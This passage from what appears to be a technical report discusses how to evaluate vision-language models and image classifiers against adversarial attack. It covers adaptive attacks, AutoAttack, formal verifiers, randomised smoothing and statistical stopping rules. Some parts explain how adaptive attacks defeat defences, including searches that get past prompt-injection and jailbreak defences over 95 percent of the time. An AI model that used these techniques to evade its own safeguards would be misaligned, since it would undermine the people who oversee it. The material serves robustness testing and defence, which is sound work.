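By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 defences they chose from three leading conferences, reducing each one's accuracy well below what its developers had claimed. The new attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence.

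Some of the original attacks also maximised a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues point out that with such a loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail to break the model. Suppose a VLM chooses among three answers and the right one is "stop". On one altered frame, it gives "stop" a probability of 40 percent and the other two answers 30 percent each. On a second, it gives "stop" 45 percent and "continue" 55 percent. The usual loss is higher for the first frame (0.92 compared with 0.80), so an attack that maximises it will select that frame, even though the VLM still answers "stop" there and fails only on the second.

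"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" found that no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences it examined, and concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks for each one. The strength of the evidence that red-teaming has found every failure mode therefore depends partly on the attackers' skill and understanding, which are hard to measure.

### A standard test and its limits

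*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program meant to make at least a basic test independent of the tester's skill. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, starting large and halving it when too few recent steps have raised the loss. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores, so a hidden gradient doesn't stop it.

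One of the gradient attacks also replaces the usual loss with one that compares the score of the right answer with the highest score among the wrong answers. This helps with very confident models. When a model gives the right answer a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes exactly zero and the attack can't make progress. The new loss avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

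Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The benchmark excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because AutoAttack may overestimate their robustness. It also publishes the results of any stronger attacks found. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that several of its models classify correctly when the attack can change each pixel value by at most about 8/255.

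| Model | Ordinary pictures | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.3 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.7 | 71.3 | 64.2 |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Highest-ranked model, 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, including k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so small changes to a picture make the network's output change abruptly. An attack on another defence, the Neural ODE model, succeeded more often when it also used pictures designed to fool the model that the defence was based on. An attacker may therefore succeed without access to the carmaker's own VLM if a closely related model is public. MeanSparse would rank first on its AutoAttack figure alone, but a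 tailored attack moved it to second.

### Robust classifiers and VLM defences in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was still one from 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent. Out of 100 images, it misclassifies about six with no attack and another 20 under attack. Models have improved considerably since 2018, but this one still fails on at least a quarter of these small images when an attacker changes them in ways people would hardly notice.

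Typical results are lower. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 leaderboard entries with ordinary classifiers. Average robust accuracy was 53 percent for CIFAR-10 and 47 percent for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, even though attackers could change each pixel value by only half as much on ImageNet. The defences also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about eight points on average for both sets, compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design. A defence that stops some attacks could therefore add mistakes in normal driving, so the carmaker would have to repeat the tests on random frames.

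For VLMs, the ARMS retraining experiment described earlier showed that a defence can stop an older attack completely and still fail against a new search. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models, some against harmful requests and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Two defences that relied on extra instructions to the model had allowed as few as 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. The researchers also held a contest in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences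 and 178 on the other.

These results don't measure attacks through images. People and search programs did well partly because gradient attacks work poorly on text, where the attacker has to replace whole words or parts of words. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries to optimise a short piece of text. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with full access to a VLM can use gradients more easily on images than on text, and can still use any attack that works through text.

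The study also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because it tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took. Its success rates therefore don't predict what someone with a laptop and 100 queries would achieve.

### How success grows with attempts

More attempts generally help an attacker, but the number of steps is a poor measure of effort. Croce and Hein ran ordinary projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps with several fixed step sizes. It tended to level off at a worse result than their own version, so running it longer would have added little. Changing the loss had a larger effect. With the same number of steps, average robust accuracy across 43 models was 54.0 percent when their attack used the usual loss and 48.5 percent with a new one.

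Repeated attempts can also find failures that one attempt misses. AutoAttack normally runs Square Attack once on each picture, with 5,000 queries. On k-Winners-Take-All, 30 runs of Square Attack and one run of a gradient attack lowered the measured robust accuracy from 18.5 to 7.4 percent. The standard test alone would have overestimated that model's robust accuracy by at least 11 points.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

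1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

But p differs from scene to scene. Suppose someone attacks the carmaker's VLM by placing random patterns on a billboard. In 1 percent of scenes a pattern works one time in ten, in 9 percent it works one time in 1,000, and in the rest it never works. The attacker succeeds in about 0.7 percent of scenes with ten attempts per scene, 6.7 percent with 1,000, and 10 percent with 10,000. The carmaker can't predict the later figures from the first, because ten attempts reveal almost nothing about the second group of scenes.

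A fixed testing budget therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the carmaker makes n independent attempts on a scene and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, an attacker who makes another n attempts with the same method has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance may be far lower, but the carmaker can't tell from this test. To bring the upper limit on the attacker's chance down to 5 percent, the carmaker needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make, all of them failures. For an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, that is roughly 58,000.

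Attackers who learn from each attempt make testing even harder for the carmaker. A whole adaptive campaign counts as only one trial, so it would take 59 campaigns without a successful attack to show that the next one has at most a 5 percent chance of success. Even that holds only if the next attacker works in the same way as the previous 59.

### Can a search be complete against every attacker?

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that defeats a defence, while the defender has to show that no method does. A tester can't show this by running every attack on a list, since no fixed collection of attacks was enough for the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

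*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* cites a 2026 theoretical result by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible attack. The result does not cover defences that change over time, and it leaves open whether a system can be safe against a restricted set of attacks.

Unless the attacker is restricted in some way, a complete search may not have a clear meaning. An unrestricted attacker could cover the car's camera with a photograph of an empty road. The VLM would answer "continue", which is correct for the picture it received, and the car would still hit the cyclist. No test of the VLM's answers can rule this out. The carmaker has to say which changes count as attacks on the model and deal with the others by other means, such as a second sensor.

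The argument that red-teaming cannot find every failure mode is therefore convincing when the attacker's abilities are left open, but a claim about an attacker with specified limits can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptographers define security against all attackers who meet certain computational assumptions, such as a limit on their time. They distinguish a system that no one has enough computing power to break from one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. A carmaker could similarly claim that its VLM resists people who can place printed material by the road but have no copy of the model. That claim would help the carmaker decide how carefully to guard the model's files.

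RobustBench offers some evidence that limited claims can last. For 17 of its 20 highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models, the best known attack lowers accuracy less than half a percentage point below the AutoAttack result. The adversarially trained model from 2018 has also held up fairly well, as its accuracy has fallen from the 47 percent that Athalye and colleagues measured to 44 percent. But experts may not have tried equally hard to break every model, and the leaderboard admits only designs that suit its standard test. The claims made for the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were also limited, and they were wrong. A precise threat model makes a claim possible to check, but checking it still requires a strong attack.

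### Repair without a finishing date

Developers can also keep finding and repairing weaknesses after release. *Defensive Sufficiency* asks when this process eventually deals with every weakness. Suppose that in round t, a weakness that is still open has at least a probability qₜ of being found and repaired, whatever happened earlier. The probability that it is still open after n rounds is then at most

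(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ) ≤ e^−(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

If the sum of the chances grows without limit, this probability falls to zero, so the developers will eventually repair the weakness. This holds even if the chances shrink over time, as long as they don't shrink too fast. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite, and the probability that the weakness is still open after n rounds is 1/(n + 1). If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is only about 0.64, and there is a 50 percent chance that the developers never repair the weakness.

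Even if a weakness is certain to be repaired eventually, the repair can take arbitrarily long. In the first example, the weakness has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving 99 rounds, and the average time to repair is infinite because a few cases last extremely long. The bound on finishing time described at the start, for a fixed list of attacks, holds only if the chance of discovery stays above some minimum in every round. If the supply of possible attacks is endless, developers can reach every attack eventually and still never finish. If they repair attack 1 in the first round, attack 2 in the second and so on, there are always attacks they haven't reached.

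The theorem also requires that repairs work and last. The carmaker might train its VLM to ignore a pattern on a billboard and find that the new version fails again on cyclists at dusk, so it should rerun the tests for all its old failures after each update. Repairs that cover whole families of attacks save many rounds of testing. If each round tests one of 1,000 equally likely attacks and each repair covers only that attack, repairing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average, compared with about 72 if the attacks form 20 equal families and each repair covers a whole family.

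The paper then models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a level of testing and repair and the attacker responds. The attacker gives up when m × μ is at least vr/c, where m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses first and μ is the rate at which it repairs successful attacks. The value of each unit of time an attack keeps working is v, the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort is r, and the cost of that effort is c. In the paper's baseline example, m and μ are both 1 and vr/c is 4, so the attacker succeeds half the time. Repairing successful attacks twice as fast lowers this to 29 percent, and repairing them four times as fast makes attacking unprofitable, even though weaknesses remain. These values are illustrative, and the result depends on the attacker weighing costs against benefits. Someone who wants to cause one crash gains little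 from an attack that keeps working, so faster repair might not discourage them.

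## Proving that no failure exists

When an attack on a model fails, a better attack might still succeed. A program called a verifier can remove that doubt for a stated set of inputs by calculating what the model could output anywhere in the set, instead of trying inputs one by one. It can sometimes prove within seconds that a classifier is right on every image in a set far too large to test.

### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

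The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have, one layer at a time. Take a tiny network that reads two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Taking the maximum with zero is called the ReLU function, and many image networks use it. The network computes the score h₁ − h₂ and outputs "stop" if the score is above zero. For a picture with x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 20, the neurons output 70 and 30, so the score is 40 and the network correctly outputs "stop".

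Now let each pixel value change by up to 5:

1. x₁ lies between 45 and 55, and x₂ between 15 and 25.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 60 and 80, and x₁ − x₂ between 20 and 40.
3. Both ranges are above zero, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The score is at least 60 − 40 = 20 and at most 80 − 20 = 60.

The score can't reach zero, so the network classifies every picture in the set as "stop". The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

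### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

If the pixels can change by up to 12, the same method puts h₁ between 46 and 94, h₂ between 6 and 54, and the score between −8 and 88. This doesn't rule out a failure, because the range includes scores below zero. But a score of −8 is impossible, because x₁ would have to be 38 in one neuron and 62 in the other.

Linear bound propagation avoids this error by tracking how each neuron depends on the pixels. Both neurons are always above zero here, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), or 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 8, the score is at least 16, and the network is safe.

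With changes of up to 19, x₁ − x₂ runs from −8 to 68, so ReLU sometimes cuts h₂ off at zero. To keep the formulas linear, the verifier replaces h₂ with a straight line that is never below it:

h₂ ≤ (68/76) × (x₁ − x₂ + 8)

At x₁ = 31 and x₂ = 1, the line gives 34, although h₂ is 30. The lower bound on the score is therefore 32 − 34 = −2, so the result is again inconclusive.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 2. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 32. Both cases are safe, so the whole set is safe. If the pixels could change by 20, x₂ could be zero, which would make the two neurons equal and the score zero. The verifier would then return that picture as a counterexample.

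Each neuron that ReLU may or may not set to zero can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce more than a billion. Good verifiers check far fewer cases individually, because tight bounds often settle a large group at once.

### Complete verifiers and the limits on their speed

A complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An incomplete one, such as interval bound propagation alone, may finish without either. A sound verifier's proofs are valid whether or not it is complete.

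Complete verification can take a lot of computation. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. As with calculating robust accuracy exactly, no known method is fast in every case, and finding one would give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that shows why it is hard to prove that no failure exists. Its networks encode 3-SAT puzzles, which ask whether some way of setting variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions. Each input stands for one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Half of the network checks the conditions, and the other half rules out values between 0 and 1. An input that breaks the safety rule is a solution to the puzzle,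 so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

This limit applies to the worst case. Four of the contest's tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each.

### What verifiers achieved in 2026

The contest's regular track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs, a rule and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (94 percent), proving that the rule held in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds without branching, settled 1,551. Branching alone doesn't explain the gap, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

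The table shows the winner's results on the benchmarks closest to the carmaker's problem.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Permitted changes | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to every pixel | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
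| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | Up to 1/255 per value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 per value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image generator | 0.5–68 million | Small ranges of five inputs | 8 | 12 | 1 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every problem for VGG-16, some of which involved changing only one pixel, but left more than a third unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any of their 45 problems. These percentages don't apply to ordinary images, because the people who proposed the benchmarks often removed easy cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes images that a basic version of linear bounds could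 verify.

In the image-generator benchmark, a generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the rule requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. The proof therefore covers the two networks together, and an error in the second could hide an error in the first.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a proof that no permitted change alters the label. One classifier in the contest, trained to be easy to verify, had a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.3 percent of images, so the classifier's true robust accuracy is between 35.5 and 36.8 percent. The top RobustBench model's 73.7 percent, at about the same limit, is much higher, but it is only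 an upper bound on that model's robust accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which has smaller pictures and fewer categories than ImageNet, the better of two classifiers had a certified accuracy of 28.4 percent for changes of only 1/255.

### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verdict of "proved" is harder to check, because the contest doesn't yet require tools to output a proof that another program could confirm. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal.

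The contest instead includes a benchmark that serves as something like a positive control. It contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding, so the organisers can catch a tool that wrongly declares those problems safe. On the benchmark's 60 problems, they penalised the contest's winner once and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, eight times for a wrong result or a missing counterexample.

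Other benchmarks do little to guard against such mistakes. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well.

SobolBox shows how a thorough search can be mistaken for a proof. It searches by sampling and optimisation, and declares a problem safe if it finds no violation. On the image generator, it found ten of the 12 known counterexamples and received penalties on the other two problems, apparently because it had declared them safe.

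Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but computers round at each step. If the carmaker's network has a score barely above zero in exact arithmetic, the chip in the car might calculate a score below zero. A proof is therefore safer if it shows that the score stays well above zero.

### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers have to follow the calculation through every layer. Randomised smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier around the old one. It adds random noise to every pixel value, asks the original classifier for a label, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that this answer stays the same for every image within a certain distance R of the original. The formula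 is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 99 percent becomes 2.326.

The formula holds because moving the image by a distance d can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most d/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. The runner-up class can't replace the top class until these two values are equal, which requires d to be at least R.

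If σ is 0.5, p_A is 99 percent and p_B is 1 percent, then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

R is an ℓ₂ distance, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The certificate therefore covers changing one colour value from 0 to 1, but not turning a pixel from black to white, which changes three values and gives a distance of √3, or about 1.73. If the change is spread evenly over a 32-by-32-pixel image, each value can move by about 5 on the scale from 0 to 255. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, each value can move by only 0.8, so making the whole image one step brighter would exceed the limit.

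Evaluators don't know p_A and p_B exactly, so they estimate them by sampling. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, gives the formula with a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, even though it covers every image within the radius.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and a 0.1 percent risk of error. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 99.93 percent, which limits R to about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 2.2. More noise increases R for the same probabilities but also hides details that the classifier needs.

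Certified accuracy on ImageNet depends on the required radius, because fewer images qualify as the radius grows. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* measured it on 500 photographs, a sample small enough to leave a margin of error of about four percentage points if half of them qualify.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in nearly a tenth of the time. On CIFAR-10, its method certified 81 percent of images against any change whose absolute pixel differences add up to at most 3, while the best earlier method in the comparison certified 29 percent. The method treats the network as linear near each image and approximates the distribution of the network's outputs. Its certificates are weaker evidence than those from standard smoothing unless they account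 for the error in these approximations.

### Brightness, rotation and camera movement

A carmaker cares more about dusk or a tilted camera than about thousands of separate pixel changes. Describing a change with one number can also make it easier to verify that a network is safe against it. In the two-neuron network, suppose the lighting adds the same amount b, between −19 and 19, to both pixels. Then x₁ + x₂ is 70 + 2b, which lies between 32 and 108, while x₁ − x₂ stays at 30 because b cancels out. Simple interval bounds put the score between 2 and 78, so the network is safe. When the two pixels could change separately by up to 19, the same method gave a range from −36 to 108.

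Real dusk also changes shadows, colours and camera noise, so a proof about b covers only uniform brightening and darkening. Researchers have developed certificates for other changes in a similar way. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reports that researchers have extended randomised smoothing to rotation, translation and more general transformations.

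The ranges can be extremely small. In the contest's indoor-object benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. If one proof covers 0.01 millimetres in each direction, covering a metre of movement would take 50,000 proofs, and those would apply to only one line through one scene.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the model and verifies both together. One contest benchmark did this with a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator takes four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, showing that the controller stayed close to a simpler model in 59. With so few inputs, a proof can cover large regions of aircraft positions, which would be impossible pixel by pixel. But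 the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

### Certificates for vision-language models

VLMs are much harder to verify than the networks in the contest. A VLM with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times the size of VGG-16 and about 90,000 times the size of the contest's CIFAR-10 transformers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certification suits individual parts, such as the image encoder. Certifying the whole process, including combining the image with text and generating an answer word by word, remains difficult.

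Smoothing can treat the VLM as a black box, but it needs a fixed set of labels to count. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that sorts the VLM's free-form answers into categories. The carmaker's VLM has only three answers, so it wouldn't need this step. The guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the text. Standard smoothing also takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. If the carmaker's VLM took a tenth of a second to answer, 10,000 samples for one frame would take about 17 minutes. The paper studies how far evaluators can reduce the number of samples and how much this shrinks the certified radius.

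*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text to describe the change. VLMs can represent images and phrases in the same embedding space, so a phrase can define a direction in that space, such as towards fog. The method calculates how far an image's embedding can move in that direction before the model's prediction changes. This can cover changes that are hard to write as a pixel formula, but the certificate applies to points in the embedding space, so the carmaker would still have to check that photographs taken in real fog have embeddings near those points.

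Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of certificate in *Lumos*. They used a programming language of the same name, designed for describing test distributions, to draw random driving scenes from a simulator and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the share that a VLM gets right. They argue that tracing a proof through models this large loses too much precision, and that outsiders can't see the parameters of commercial models. The second objection wouldn't apply to a carmaker that owns its model.

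The tests covered two 7-billion-parameter VLMs, with 200 scenes for each combination of task and weather. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL answered correctly in 83.2 percent of clear scenes (confidence interval 78 to 88 percent) but only 6 percent of scenes with heavy rain (3 to 10 percent). The exact sample size for clear weather is uncertain, because 83.2 percent of 200 is not a whole number. LLaVA, however, was better at deciding whether to brake in rain, with a confidence interval of 58 to 71 percent, compared with 19 to 30 percent in clear weather.

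Like the rule of three, these certificates only put an upper bound on the failure rate. Even if a VLM got all 200 scenes right, the same kind of interval would still include failure rates of up to 1.8 percent.

### What a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate proves that a model's output stays the same for all images close to a given one, which is useful only if the output for that image is right. If the carmaker's VLM outputs "continue" for a cyclist at dusk, a certificate for that frame proves that it makes the same mistake on every nearby frame. Certifying a million frames covers only a tiny neighbourhood around each. The next frame from the road will almost certainly fall outside all of them, because a slight movement of the car changes many pixels by more than the certificate allows.

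The rule can also be wrong or debatable, like REVELIO's rule about covered sockets. In the Lumos test, the correct answer to "Is a right turn possible?" was always yes. In one rainy scene, Qwen2-VL answered that a turn was "not advisable" because of poor visibility, and this counted as a failure. Proving a model correct under this rule would mean proving that it never gives such a cautious answer.

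Most certificates also cover only the model. The carmaker might prove that its VLM answers "stop" for a whole set of frames, but the car can still hit someone if the camera freezes, the answer arrives late or the brakes fail. To cover those failures, the carmaker needs a rule about the car's behaviour and a model of the other parts, and either may also be wrong.

### Testing only what the proof leaves open

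Proof and sampling can share the work. If a proof covers everything except a region that contains a share w of all inputs, then all failures must be in that region. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, show how much testing this saves. By the rule of three, n clean tests inside the region bound its failure rate at about 3/n, so the overall failure rate is at most 3w/n. To bring this below a target τ, the tester needs

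n ≥ 3w/τ

For a target of one failure in a billion, testing alone would take 3 billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but one input in 1,000, the number falls to 3 million. If it covers all but one in a million, 3,000 are enough. If the proof leaves out fewer than one input in a billion, no tests are necessary.

Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, decides at each step whether to attempt a proof or run more tests. In one experiment, it had to determine whether a program's rate of heavy-load warnings was above or below a threshold. It needed about 520 runs, while random testing had not settled the question after 200,000 when the threshold was close to the true rate. But on a collection of 126 small programs, DiSE gave the narrower interval on 64 and random testing on 62, so combining proof with testing isn't always better. All the programs worked with whole numbers, and none was a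 neural network.

The carmaker can't yet apply this directly to its VLM, because existing proofs cover such a small share of road frames that w would be close to 1. But it could apply this to the whole car by adding a short program that changes "continue" to "stop" whenever the radar reports an object within ten metres. The program is simple enough to verify completely, so the car could then ignore a nearby object only when the radar missed it. If the radar misses a nearby object in 1 frame in 1,000, the carmaker needs about 3,000 tests on such frames without a failure to show that the car ignores a nearby object in at most 1 frame in a million. Without the radar check, it would need 3 million random frames.

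The saving depends on knowing w. If the radar really misses objects in 1 frame in 100, the same 3,000 tests support a bound of only 1 in 100,000. The tests must also use a random sample of the frames where the radar fails, which may be hard to collect.

If the carmaker has neither proved a region safe nor tested it, the bound on the failure rate must assume that every input in that region fails. Suppose a proof covers 99 percent of inputs, and 3,000 tests with no failures cover another 0.9 percent. The tested region adds at most 0.0009 percentage points to the failure rate, but the remaining 0.1 percent of inputs could all be failures. The overall bound is therefore just over 0.1 percent, and more tests in the region already sampled would barely lower it.

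## Deciding when to stop and what to claim

Most searches end without a proof, when the money runs out or new failures stop appearing. The claims evaluators can then make depend partly on their stopping rule, the condition they set in advance for ending the search.

### Six stopping rules

| The search ends when | What the evaluators can claim | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The budget runs out | They ran a stated number of tests | The size of the budget has no connection with what remains |
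| Coverage reaches a target | They tested every listed condition a stated number of times | The list is incomplete, or each condition has too few tests |
| The last k tests reveal no new failure mode | New modes are rare in the distribution they sampled | They chose when to stop by watching the results |
| The estimated number of remaining modes falls below a limit | Few modes remain among those the method can find | Many estimators give only a lower bound |
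| Attackers have made a stated effort | Similar attackers would probably find little more | Other attackers have better methods |
| Another test costs more than its expected benefit | More tests of this kind aren't worth the money | Nobody knows how much harm an undiscovered mode would do |

With a fixed budget, the results can't influence when the search ends, so calculations that assume a fixed number of tests, such as the rule of three, remain valid. A fixed budget has this advantage even though it seems the least informative of these rules.

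The cost rule is hard to apply, although it sounds more rational. Suppose the carmaker pays 50 cents to render and judge a frame, and finding and repairing a failure mode prevents $100,000 of harm on average. Testing is worthwhile as long as the discovery probability is above 1 in 200,000. At the discovery probability of 0.12 percent in the earlier example, each 50-cent test has an expected benefit of $120, so the carmaker should continue. But showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability has fallen to 1 in 200,000 takes about 600,000 tests without finding a new mode, and costs $300,000. The carmaker also has to guess the $100,000 figure, because nobody has seen the failures it applies to.

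### Waiting for 300 tests without a discovery

Suppose the carmaker decides in advance to test 300 independent frames, and none of them reveals a new failure mode. By the rule of three, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the discovery probability is below about 1 percent.

It can't say this if it simply keeps testing until 300 frames in a row reveal nothing new. Suppose the VLM has so many rare failure modes that the discovery probability stays at 1 percent however many the carmaker finds. A run of 300 will still turn up eventually, after an average of

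(1/0.99³⁰⁰ − 1)/0.01 ≈ 1,940 tests

The chance of such a run within 3,000 tests is about 80 percent. Even at a discovery probability of 2 percent, the carmaker would get one after an average of about 21,400 tests. A tester who keeps testing can always meet this rule, so meeting it is weak evidence.

The carmaker can avoid the problem by choosing beforehand which tests will count, such as the last 300 of 3,000. Or it can end the search after the long run, then draw 300 new frames and calculate the bound from those alone. The same caution applies to WM-Cov's stopping rule, because it relies partly on a recent window of runs.

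### Methods that allow watching

If the 300 new frames reveal another failure mode, the carmaker will want to keep searching and test again later. Each test gives an unfinished search another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total chance at 5 percent, the carmaker can divide it among the tests, with 2.5 percent for the first, 1.25 percent for the second, and half as much each time after that. The first test then needs 368 frames without a new failure mode, the second 437, and the third 505.

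The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets testers check the result after every frame. It compares two possible discovery probabilities. Suppose the carmaker would continue the search at 1 percent but would accept 0.25 percent. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes as follows:

- A frame that reveals nothing new multiplies the score by 0.9975/0.99, or about 1.0076.
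- A frame that reveals a new failure mode multiplies it by 0.0025/0.01, or 0.25.

The search ends when the score reaches 20, which takes 397 frames if no new mode appears. Each new mode adds about 184 frames.

This works because the score can't be expected to grow while the discovery probability is still 1 percent. The average multiplier is then

0.99 × (0.9975/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.25 = 1

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, since otherwise the average winnings would be more than the game allows. At a higher discovery probability, the game is worse than fair. The carmaker therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of stopping while the discovery probability is still 1 percent or more, however often it looks. New discoveries lower the probability as the search goes on, but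 the game turns in the carmaker's favour only once the probability is below 1 percent.

A fixed-size test needs 299 frames for the same bound, about 100 fewer. But it fails if a single new mode appears, which would happen 53 percent of the time even at the acceptable probability of 0.25 percent.

Like the earlier estimates, the score needs random frames, each from a different scene, so the carmaker should run its adaptive search separately.

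### What standards and developers require

Carmakers already have a standard, ISO 21448, for some failures of this kind. It covers harm from a system that has no electronic fault but misjudges a situation, such as an automatic brake that stops the car for no reason. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard requires the manufacturer to identify each kind of hazardous behaviour and set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk it considers reasonable. The manufacturer then turns this criterion into a validation target, which defines which test result counts as a pass.

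The tests must cover known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones meets the acceptance criterion. For the unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. A manufacturer can therefore comply without finding every hazardous scenario, as long as the ones it misses cause little enough harm in total.

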